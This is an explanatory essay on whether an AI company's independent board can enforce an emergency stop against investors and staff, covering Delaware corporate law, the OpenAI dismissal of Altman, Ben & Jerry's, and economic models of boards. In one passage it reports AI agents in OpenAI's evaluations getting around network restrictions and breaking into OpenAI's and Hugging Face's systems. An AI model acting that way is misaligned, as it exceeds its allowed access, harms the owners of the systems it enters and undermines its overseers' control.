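# Whether an independent board can stop an AI company against the wishes of its investors and employees

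## What an emergency stop asks of a board

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for running the company. It appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the managers who handle the business day to day. Some companies that build advanced AI have also given their boards the job of holding the company to a safety mission, even when that costs investors money. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company picks four of the seven directors.

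The directors of an AI company may conclude that a model close to release is dangerous, or that the chief executive is, while most investors and staff want to press on. The directors can then vote for an emergency stop, which is a decision, against strong opposition, to remove top executives or to halt the training, release or use of a model. The outcome in the weeks after the vote is harder to predict. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman had the job back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

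### Directors, managers and stockholders

Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets most of the rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Directors act as a body, by majority vote of those present at a valid meeting. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts. Stockholders elect the directors but do not run the company. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's. The board ordinarily does not need stockholders' consent to dismiss a chief executive or delay a product.

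However, stockholders who dislike a decision can change the board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause. A staggered board slows them down because only some of the directors, usually a third, come up for election each year, and stockholders can remove a director early only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. A majority then needs two annual elections to replace most of the board.

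A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the company's value. Supervoting shares often carry 10 or even 50 votes each, where an ordinary share has one. *Supervoters and Stocks*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, names founders and managers as the typical holders. The IoD's *What are dual-class shares?* gives the example of the Ford family, which controls 40% of the votes at Ford with 4% of the equity. A person or group with enough votes to elect most directors, or otherwise to dominate the company, is a controlling stockholder. Under the Delaware Code, a third of the votes can be enough if the holder also has managerial authority and the combination amounts to majority control in practice.

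An independent director, in the ordinary sense, has no job at the company and no material tie to its managers or controlling owner. The official tests are narrower. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. It does not count anyone as independent who worked for the company in the past three years, or who took more than $120,000 from it in a twelve-month period, apart from directors' fees and certain pensions. But the exchange's stated concern is independence from management, so even a large shareholding does not disqualify a director. A venture investor who would lose a fortune if a product were halted can count as independent. A company also does not need an independent majority if one holder or group has more than half the votes. Delaware's test for a "disinterested" director is closer to what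 matters in an emergency stop, because it depends on whether the person has a material interest in the particular transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does.

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in the certificate of incorporation. Delaware has allowed this form since 2013, but no court there had ruled on the directors' duties until July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. Stockholders sued over a financing that would raise some investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and the court dismissed the claims. It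 applied a safe harbor that protects a director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

The case was about raising money, but the same standard would seem to give a board wide discretion to shelve a profitable model, and equal discretion to approve a dangerous one. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter gives no remedy to members of the public who bear the risk. Directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Those stockholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

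All of these rules assign formal authority, the legal right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over what the company decides and whether the decision lasts. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the source of this distinction, observes that shareholders have limited control over their boards, that top executives may dominate those boards, and that executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. It attributes this deference to a lack of information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less about the options risks picking something worse, and so approves the subordinate's proposal. Superiors defer even more when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent.

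Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out subordinates who quit, because the superior in it never chooses anything that makes the subordinate worse off than doing nothing would. They note that quitting becomes relevant once the superior's choice can leave the subordinate much worse off. An emergency stop is that kind of choice for employees who hold shares, so a board has real authority here only if its decision lasts.

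### Removing a person and halting a project

A dismissal can take effect within minutes of the vote. The directors can prepare it in secret, and have good reason to, because a chief executive with a week's warning can use it to gather allies. Dismissing someone does not always require technical knowledge. OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which directors can judge from their own dealings with a person. But the board can also easily reverse a dismissal with another vote, at least while the person is willing to return and the staff are still in place.

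Halting an activity is slower and more public. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is an odd but useful precedent for an AI company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents had time to act because sales would continue until the license expired. In 2022, before it expired, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives this account. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

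Unilever found another way to keep the activity going, so it did not have to reinstate anyone or win over the directors. A halt can be evaded this way because many people have to comply with it for as long as it lasts, whereas a dismissal is complete once the person has gone. To halt a model, directors also need some view of what it can do and how good its safeguards are, and most of what they know about both will come from the people who built it.

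Halts have an advantage over dismissing a chief executive because they can be partial or temporary. A board can delay a release for six weeks while engineers run more tests, then lift the hold without anyone losing face. But a halt can come too late, because once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the board cannot recall the copies.

### Four tests of a board's power

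The company's governing documents often settle whether the board has the legal right to order an emergency stop, but they can also divide a power between two parties. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors had charge of the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. A decision about who may sell the ice cream plausibly falls within both parties' authority.

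To order an emergency stop, a board needs to know about the danger. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If people with full access needed two months, part-time directors who hear about such things through management would probably need longer. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible in ordinary business, but in an emergency the board may have to stop those same officers.

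A board that votes for an emergency stop needs other people to carry it out. Engineers must stop a training run, an interim chief executive must agree to serve, and suppliers of computing power must keep serving the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders." They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and unlike most shareholders, they can cripple the company by withdrawing what they provide. The chapter argues that Anthropic and OpenAI built defenses against shareholders, who are less of a threat than superstakeholders.

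A board's decision must also survive the following weeks. Its opponents can reverse it by getting new directors appointed, by getting the existing directors to back down, or by finding a workaround, as Unilever did. Altman's dismissal was within the board's legal rights and he did leave the post, but the decision was reversed within days.

Rosenbacke and colleagues work with a similar list of authority, information, independence and time. They treat time as a limit on the other three, since a right to intervene is worth little once it is too late to help. They also set a stricter standard of proof, under which a stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact." That standard may be too strict for a power that works by deterrence. A chief executive who expects the board to block a release may never propose it, so a board can have real authority without having used it.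 But outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such a board from one that would give in to pressure.

### Two ways to be wrong

A board can fail to order a stop that the company needed, or order one that was a mistake. Fried and Reiter write that directors who guard a mission may "do too little" or "do too much." Most critics of AI company boards expect them to do too little, because the company depends on investors for cash and on employees who want their shares to rise. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a parallel with the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, yet never used its strongest sanction before the bank collapsed in 2023.

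Fried and Reiter accept that danger but stress the opposite one. They argue that directors who answer to nobody may harm both investors and the directors' own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in Israel, but their decision led to an arrangement under which sales there continue indefinitely. A board that passes all four tests may still use its power badly, and if Fried and Reiter are right about cases like Ben & Jerry's, reversing a board's decision is sometimes a correction.

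The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz describe the trade-off with simple algebra in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Two fallible reviewers judge a project independently, and each approves it with probability p. The project goes ahead with probability p² if it needs both approvals, and with probability p(2 − p) if it needs only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer would approve the release of 80% of harmless AI models and 30% of dangerous ones. If the chief executive and the board must both agree, 64% of harmless models and 9% of dangerous ones reach the public. If either can approve a release alone, the figures are 96% and 51%. Requiring both approvals therefore blocks most of the dangerous models, but also about a third of the harmless ones.

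Which arrangement is better depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz score an organization by αx₁f₁ − (1 − α)x₂f₂, where α is the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one, x₂ the loss from a bad one, and f₁ and f₂ the chances that good and bad projects go ahead. With the numbers above, and 95% of models harmless, the double check scores higher only if the loss from a dangerous release is more than about 14.5 times the gain from a harmless one. If 99% are harmless, the ratio has to exceed 75. Someone who fears that a bad model could kill a great many people will readily accept that the loss is that large, but an investor who thinks the worst case is a lawsuit and a bad quarter will not. The two can therefore want different boards even if they agree on how boards behave.

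The formula holds only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. A board that learns about a model from the chief executive's slides does not meet that condition, so its approval adds less protection than the formula implies.

The effect of a voting rule also depends on whether the board is voting to continue or to halt. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz show that if a committee of fixed size needs wider agreement to approve a project, it accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones. Requiring wider agreement to halt has the opposite effect, because a divided board leaves the project running. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single government-backed AI project, puts heavy weight on avoiding a missed stop. Any member of staff worried about imminent and extreme risks could trigger a first halt, longer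 pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and the technical team would have to make a safety case to the board before training resumed. Anthropic's arrangements partly favor continuing, since a supermajority of stockholders could remove the trust's power, a provision Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch."

### The available evidence

Statutes and company documents establish who has the right to act, but that right may never have been tested against opposition. Economic models can explain why an uninformed board gives way, but not how often it does. Researchers have large samples of chief executives whom boards dismissed, mostly at ordinary companies where the dispute was over performance rather than public danger. Counts of halted projects are also ambiguous. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that frequent stops may reflect either a watchful supervisor or poor control earlier in the process.

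Case histories are the most direct evidence on this question, but there are very few. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, where self-appointed guardians can override investors to serve a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies have missions that fit well with profit. Even in the best-known case, OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, the reason is disputed. Fried and Reiter believe that concern for OpenAI's safety mission was at least part of it, while Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about AI safety.

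## What company law lets directors and stockholders do to each other

A Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive with few votes. Section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law, the state's main company statute, puts the board in charge of the business, and section 142 leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws or the board. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting, and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them sign, so a chief executive who sits on the board can force the others to meet by refusing to sign.

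Directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove one another, so a chief executive the board dismisses keeps their board seat, vote and access to company records unless a contract requires them to resign as a director.

### What stockholders can do in return

Stockholders cannot order the board to take the chief executive back, but they can replace the directors. Section 141(k) lets a majority remove directors without giving a reason. But if the certificate of incorporation gives one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, only that class's holders can remove them without cause. This exception, which matters a great deal for AI companies, means that ordinary investors could own 99% of a company's value and have no vote on removing those directors.

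How quickly stockholders can remove directors depends largely on whether they can act by written consent, which means signing instead of voting at a meeting. Section 228, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, requires no advance notice. The signers need as many votes as they would at a meeting where every share voted, and they have 60 days from the first delivered signature to collect them. The other stockholders must be told promptly afterwards. A company can take away this right in its certificate of incorporation, and many listed companies have.

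Under Section 223, the directors still in office fill empty board seats, even if only one director is left, unless the company's documents provide otherwise. This gives the last director to resign a lot of power over who replaces the others. A director who resigns as of a future date can also vote on a successor. If all the directors resign at once, any officer or stockholder can call a meeting to elect a new board, including officers who were in conflict with the old one.

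### A dismissal on a Friday

Suppose a board votes 4–3 in November to dismiss the chief executive, and the next annual meeting is in May. Who elects the directors determines how soon opponents of the dismissal can replace them.

An investor who holds 60% of the votes and can use written consent may be able to replace the board in an evening. The investor signs a document that removes all seven directors and names seven others, and delivers it to the company's office. The new directors waive notice of their first meeting and rehire the chief executive before the staff return on Monday. A board that expects this can delay it slightly by setting a record date, the day on which a person must own shares for their signature to count. The date can be up to ten days after the board's resolution. If the board has not set one, the record date is the day the company receives the first signed consent.

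The old directors could also argue that the removal was invalid. Under section 225, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, can decide who holds a contested office. A stockholder, a director, or an officer whose title is in dispute, such as the dismissed chief executive, can bring the case. The court can move quickly, but a case can still take weeks, during which employees may not know whose instructions to follow.

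Stockholders need much longer to replace the board if thousands of investors own the shares, the board is staggered and the certificate rules out written consent. They can then remove a director early only for cause, and disagreeing with a dismissal is unlikely to count as cause. They cannot call a special meeting unless the certificate or bylaws give them that right. They have to wait until May, when two or three of the seven seats come up for election, and then until the following May for the next group. Winning a majority against a united board therefore takes 18 months.

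The 4–3 vote shortens the wait, because the opponents already have three directors on their side. If one of the other four is up for election in May and loses, the opponents gain a majority after six months. The board cannot postpone the election indefinitely, because any stockholder or director can ask the court to order an annual meeting once it is 30 days overdue. How much time a staggered board gives directors therefore depends on how divided they are and whose terms expire first.

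If a nonprofit or a trust elects the directors, investors may never be able to vote them out. The body that holds the electing shares can act as fast as the 60% investor, since it too can sign a written consent, but its own rules may slow it down. The board of a Delaware nonprofit, for example, has to hold a meeting unless its members are unanimous. If the nonprofit's directors or the trustees oppose the dismissal, they could replace the company's directors and have it reversed within days. If they support it, opponents have to persuade them, sue them, or use any override in the founding documents, such as the supermajority provision at Anthropic.

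In all three cases, the fastest way to reverse the decision is for one of the four directors to change their mind over the weekend and the board to vote again, which doesn't require replacing anyone.

### Protection for honest decisions

Delaware's guide to its company law lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions, and the business judgment rule protects directors who make them. Under this rule, a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. If a plaintiff cannot rebut the presumption, the court considers only whether the decision had some rational purpose, not whether it was wise.

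Directors who dismiss a chief executive secretly and in a hurry risk acting without being adequately informed. Soon after the OpenAI crisis, the law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that OpenAI's directors had considered all the material information, including a pending sale of employees' shares. The firm notes that Delaware courts look favorably on boards that consult competent lawyers and financial advisers at length. However, any of those advisers might warn the chief executive, so the consultation that helps a board defend a dismissal in court can also make the dismissal harder to carry out.

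The rule is also a defense against liability, but the 60% investor in the Friday example can remove the directors without proving anyone liable, even if a court would find that they behaved impeccably.

### When a board obstructs the vote

Directors who expect to lose a vote may be tempted to change the rules. Delaware's courts have restrained this since *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), in which a board facing a challenge moved the annual meeting to a remote town and to a date about a month earlier. The board had the legal power to make both changes, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the change of date, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible."

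*Blasius v. Atlas* (1988) is closer to the dilemma of a safety-minded board. Blasius, an investor with about 9% of the shares, wanted to expand the board of the mining company Atlas from seven to fifteen by written consent and fill the eight new seats. Atlas's directors quickly added two seats and filled them, which left too few open seats for Blasius to win a majority. The Court of Chancery accepted that the directors had acted in good faith and might have been right about Blasius's plans, but it still struck down the move. Directors who act mainly to impede a stockholder vote need a compelling justification. Believing that they know better than the stockholders does not qualify, because stockholders have the right to choose the directors.

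In *Coster v. UIP* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court combined these precedents into a single test. The board must show that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and did not act to keep itself in power. Its response must also be reasonable, and must not coerce stockholders or block their vote. The board in that case passed the test. It had sold a stake to a longtime employee to break a deadlock between two owners who each held half the shares, and to keep a court from appointing a custodian, which might have threatened the business.

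No court has decided whether the danger from an AI model could justify delaying a stockholder vote. Under *Coster*, a board might be able to justify a short delay so that stockholders could read the safety evidence. It would have much more trouble defending an attempt to dilute its opponents' votes, such as the dividend of voting shares that the CBS board approved in 2018 to weaken its controlling owner. These cases mostly limit what a board can do during a fight for control. A class of stock or a staggered board that has been in the certificate for years is much safer from challenge, so a company that wants its directors to keep their seats after an emergency stop has to adopt such protections well in advance.

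### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware law also gives directors a reason not to ignore serious risks. Under *Caremark* (1996), they must make a good-faith effort to have some system that brings such risks to their attention. They can be liable if they have no such system or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Plaintiffs rarely win, because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

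*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the duty more force. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The stockholder's complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems to the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. A later ruling applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board and its oversight of aircraft safety.

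Model safety seems at least as central to a frontier AI company as keeping out listeria is to an ice cream maker. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, by two practicing lawyers and a corporate governance scholar, argues that boards should expect courts to take an interest in how they oversee AI risk. It recommends that executives have a formal channel for reporting safety problems to the board.

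The oversight cases require directors to inform themselves about a model's dangers, but not to stop its release. Directors who never ask about the dangers risk liability. But the business judgment rule will probably protect directors who receive a frightening report, discuss it in good faith and release the model anyway, as long as the release is legal. The cases therefore do little about a board that knows the danger and gives in to pressure. The plaintiffs are also stockholders suing over harm to the company, so they have little to sue over when the danger falls mostly on outsiders.

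### Contracts that take the decision away

A board may have signed away some of its powers before the emergency begins. The leading example is the investment bank Moelis & Company. When it went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also had a contract that required his approval for major decisions. Such a contract can let a founder keep a veto even after selling most of their shares and losing the votes that came with them.

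A pension fund sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down many of the terms, including 18 requirements for the founder's advance approval, because section 141(a) gives the management of the company to the board. The Delaware General Assembly responded with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on July 17 and which added section 122(18). That section, in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, lets a company promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take a specified action, or will take it only with someone else's consent. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return, which can be as little as the stockholder's agreement to do or not do something.

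The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on January 20, 2026, but only because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid or rule on the substance of section 122(18). The court distinguished a void contract, which never has any effect, from a voidable one, which operates until someone successfully challenges it. It treated this contract as voidable, and therefore open to challenge only for a limited time, because the founder could have obtained the same powers by putting them in the certificate.

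Such a contract can directly restrict an emergency stop. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), a ruling from June 30, 2026, describes an agreement that required an insurance company's founders to approve any hiring, dismissal or replacement of its chief executive. The founders kept this right as long as they owned at least 10% of the shares, even after they sold enough to lose their majority. If the board had voted to dismiss the chief executive without their approval, it would have broken the contract.

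Stockholders challenged the agreement, and the settlement that Laster approved removed dismissals from the list of decisions that need the founders' consent. For the remaining decisions, the board can now act without the founders if its duties require it, but it normally has to give them notice and a hearing first. The founders can also sue over whether the action was necessary. This may be a sensible compromise for ordinary business, but a board that had to follow the same procedure before an emergency stop would lose the advantage of surprise.

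Section 122(18) could also favor caution, because its wording would let a company promise a safety-minded stockholder not to release a model without the approval of a named outside body. A company can protect its board from these contracts, but its certificate has to do so explicitly. According to the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), the usual statement that the board manages the company does not limit what the company can give up by contract. A certificate could instead forbid any contract that restricts the board's right to dismiss the chief executive or halt a model.

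### Who counts as independent since 2025

In 2025 Delaware rewrote section 144, its rule on conflicts of interest, through SB 21. At a listed company, a court must now presume that a director has no personal interest in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules. If a controlling stockholder is involved, the board must apply the same criteria to the director's ties with that stockholder. A challenger can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts," and nomination by an interested person is not enough by itself.

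The amendment also created safe harbors that generally protect a company's deal with its controlling stockholder from fiduciary lawsuits if either an informed committee of disinterested directors approves it or the disinterested stockholders vote for it. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals to be protected, unless it is shown to be fair.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the safe harbors under the state constitution on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. The dispute concerned the energy company Clearway's purchase of assets from its majority stockholder. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a committee had approved the purchase, and Clearway's board had judged the committee's members independent by New York Stock Exchange standards. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the Supreme Court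 found the legislature had acted within its authority and had not taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity. The Supreme Court did not decide how much evidence a challenger needs to overcome the presumption of independence.

SB 21 matters mostly after an emergency stop. Dismissing a chief executive is not usually a deal with a controlling stockholder, but a settlement of the resulting dispute may be. A controlling investor might, for example, offer new money if the board drops its halt and licenses the model to the investor's other company. Two directors who count as independent under the exchange's rules could approve the deal, and other stockholders would then find it hard to challenge. Those directors might be friends of the investor or hope for seats on other boards. SB 21 still lets courts block devices meant to prevent a change in the board's membership.

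The amendment's new definition of a controlling stockholder includes anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors. On its face, this covers a nonprofit or trust that has no money at stake but holds that right at a company with a safety mission. This could reduce the legal risk for trustees who replace a board hastily but in good faith, because under the amendment a controlling stockholder does not owe damages in that role for mere carelessness.

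### Public benefit companies and the attorney general

An ordinary company's directors can justify an expensive halt if they can connect it to the stockholders' long-run interests, which they can usually do when the alternative is a disaster that would be blamed on the company. Their case is weaker if they admit that the halt will cost stockholders money and serves only the public. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery refused to let the directors of craigslist, the classified advertising site, use the site's community mission to justify a measure they had taken against a minority investor.

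Directors of a public benefit corporation avoid most of this difficulty, because section 365 requires them to weigh the public purpose and gives their decisions the safe harbor that the Court of Chancery applied in July 2026. Under the Delaware Code, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has also not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so they usually will not have to pay damages.

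Only stockholders can sue to enforce the board's duty to balance profit against other interests, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake that depends heavily on whether the company is listed. If a large AI company is private and worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs need 2% of the shares, or $10 billion in stock. Once it goes public they need only $2 million in stock, which a few early employees could put together. The employees could argue that the board had neglected safety, but investors could use the same section to argue that it had neglected profit, and judges would defer to the board in both cases. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. These reports might give plaintiffs some evidence, but much too late to affect a decision about a particular model.

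A state attorney general has a stronger position when the company's parent is a nonprofit. The public is the beneficiary of a charity but cannot easily sue, so the attorney general can sue on its behalf if directors misuse the charity's assets or abandon its purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's attorney general challenged the directors of a family foundation over a stock transaction, and the state's Supreme Court judged their conduct by the standards it uses for business directors. The power to sue also gives attorneys general leverage in negotiations, such as those that Delaware's and California's held over the terms of OpenAI's restructuring.

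Lawyers disagree about how far a nonprofit's directors can put its purpose ahead of money. The law firm Foley & Lardner doubts that OpenAI's directors could serve "all of humanity" and disregard the for-profit arm's investors and employees. It thinks Altman's quick return suggests that the directors should have given more weight to the financial benefits he brought. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission, even a vague one. This second view seems closer to charity law. Altman's return is evidence about bargaining power, but no court ruled on whether the directors had misjudged their duties.

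An attorney general has much less power over a for-profit company that has no nonprofit parent. The subchapter on public benefit corporations gives the office no role in enforcing the directors' duty to balance interests. Under section 124, the attorney general can sue to dissolve any corporation or to stop it from doing business it has no authority to do, but an AI company's certificate authorizes it to build AI models. Even when there is a nonprofit parent, a lawsuit is slow, while opponents can reverse a board's decision over a weekend. The attorney general is also likely to know less about the model than the directors do.

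Foley & Lardner write that lawyers often have to remind themselves not to confuse legal control with actual power. Under the Delaware Code, a good lawyer can usually work out quickly who may dismiss a particular company's chief executive and who may appoint a replacement. But section 142 also allows any officer to resign at any time by written notice, so directors who appoint an interim chief executive can't be sure that person will stay for even a few days.

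## Economic models of why a board with the right to act may not be able to

Economists have modeled several ways in which a board can hold every legal power and still leave the decisions to others. In the simplest, from Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior defers to a subordinate because it doesn't know enough to choose. The superior could be a board and the subordinate its management. Each tries to find out which of several projects is worth doing, and the board succeeds with probability E and management with probability e. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it prefers, whatever management proposes. Otherwise it accepts management's proposal, if there is one. So the board decides with probability E, and management in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

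Suppose part-time directors learn the facts 10% of the time (E = 0.1) and full-time managers 80% of the time (e = 0.8). The board then makes 10% of the decisions itself. In 72% of cases only management knows the facts, and the board approves its choice. In the other 18% neither side knows enough, and nothing goes ahead. If the two sides would pick the same project two times out of three, then nobody overrules the directors, but a third of the choices they approve, or 24% of all cases, are projects that an informed board would not have chosen.

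A board can only partly solve this by working harder. Managers in the model put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the board to overrule them, so closer oversight means the company finds fewer of them. The board also investigates less when it trusts the managers and thinks they are well informed. That is usually a sensible use of directors' time, but it means a board with an able, well-liked chief executive will have very little information of its own if the two ever fall out.

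A board can be stronger than the basic model suggests. Rubber-stamping makes sense for uninformed directors only if the wrong project is no worse than no project. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options would do real damage, the board can refuse to approve anything until management produces evidence that rules that option out. An AI company's board could likewise refuse to approve a release until it has seen the test results. But this works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the board can verify once it has it. If managers can offer only their judgment that a model seems safe, the board still has to trust them.

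A board's power also depends on whether it must approve a project in advance or can only stop it later. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement in which managers start without permission and the board can intervene afterwards at a high cost. The board then steps in only when the harm exceeds that cost. If halting a finished model would lose $2 billion in sales, a board that weighs only money will let through any problem it expects to cost less than that, including some that would have led it to refuse permission at the start. Managers may also gain by bringing a doubtful proposal late, when the board has little time to investigate, though the delay can make directors suspicious.

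Managers do not always gain by sharing what they know with the board. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers who learn the facts 80% of the time will help the board investigate only if the board's preferred project would give them, on average, more than 80% of the benefit they would get from their own. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) summarizes a 2007 model of boards by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira that addresses a similar problem. In their model, a chief executive who tells the directors more gets better advice, but the directors also monitor the chief executive more closely and may block a favorite project. Chief executives therefore tell strict boards less, and stockholders can be better off with a friendly board that will not use what it hears against the chief executive.

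This result is a problem for emergency stops, because a board known for stopping things would hear less about the reasons to stop. The problem is smaller if directors have other sources, such as outside testers or employees who can report to them directly.

### Directors who will not vote against the chief executive

In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach model how a board can lose its independence without anyone behaving improperly. The board sees the company's early results and forms a view of the chief executive's ability. It then dismisses the chief executive or bargains with them over pay and who joins the board. Later, the board decides whether to put effort into assessing the chief executive again, and it can still dismiss them afterwards. Chief executives prefer directors who are unlikely to make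 this second assessment. Those who have done well can insist on such directors, because the board expects any likely successor to be worse.

*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why a board bargaining with its chief executive gives up some independence as well as agreeing to higher pay. Directors think their present level of independence is about right, so a small reduction seems almost harmless to them, while every extra dollar of salary costs the company a dollar. If this is how boards weaken, an AI company's board will probably be weakest after a run of successful models, when the next model may also be the most dangerous. A trust or foundation that appoints the directors should slow this loss of independence, because the chief executive then has to bargain with people outside the boardroom.

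Independent directors may still be afraid to oppose the chief executive. Warther's *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (1998) models a board in which each director has some private evidence about the chief executive. Directors who reveal unfavorable evidence risk losing their seats if they are in the minority. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu study a similar penalty and show that it can lead a board to keep a chief executive whom most directors privately consider incompetent.

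In an invented example, a dismissal needs four votes out of seven, and one director has decided that the chief executive must go. If each of the other six has an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the probability that at least three will is 66%. If each has a 30% chance, the probability falls to 26%. A moderate loss of confidence in colleagues therefore turns a likely win into a likely defeat, and everyone else on the board is doing the same calculation. Directors could solve the problem by talking beforehand, but Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu find that the problem persists if talking is difficult or risky enough. It often is, since a colleague may tell the chief executive.

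In this model, directors vote according to their own evidence if they own enough shares to outweigh the penalty for dissenting and losing the vote. Some safety-minded companies try to keep directors honest by giving them no financial stake, but those directors would need an equally strong motive of another kind. Good public news also makes directors more timid, because those with private doubts expect the others to support a chief executive who seems to be succeeding. Boards may therefore wait until the damage is obvious, which could be too late with a dangerous AI model.

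Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) show that a board can keep even a chief executive who all its members agree is bad. In their model, the directors disagree about who should take over, and a faction may block a better candidate now to preserve its chance of installing its own favorite later. An emergency dismissal could face the same problem if the directors have not agreed on a successor.

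### People the company cannot replace

A well-informed and united board may still depend on people it can't command. Economists have traditionally held that power inside a company comes from owning its assets, because the owner of a factory can shut people out of it. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales proposed that power also comes from access to resources that are critical to the business, such as a machine, an idea or a key person. Employees who get that access and build specialized skills around it become hard to replace. This gives them power that doesn't come from the certificate of incorporation, and the directors can't remove it by a vote.

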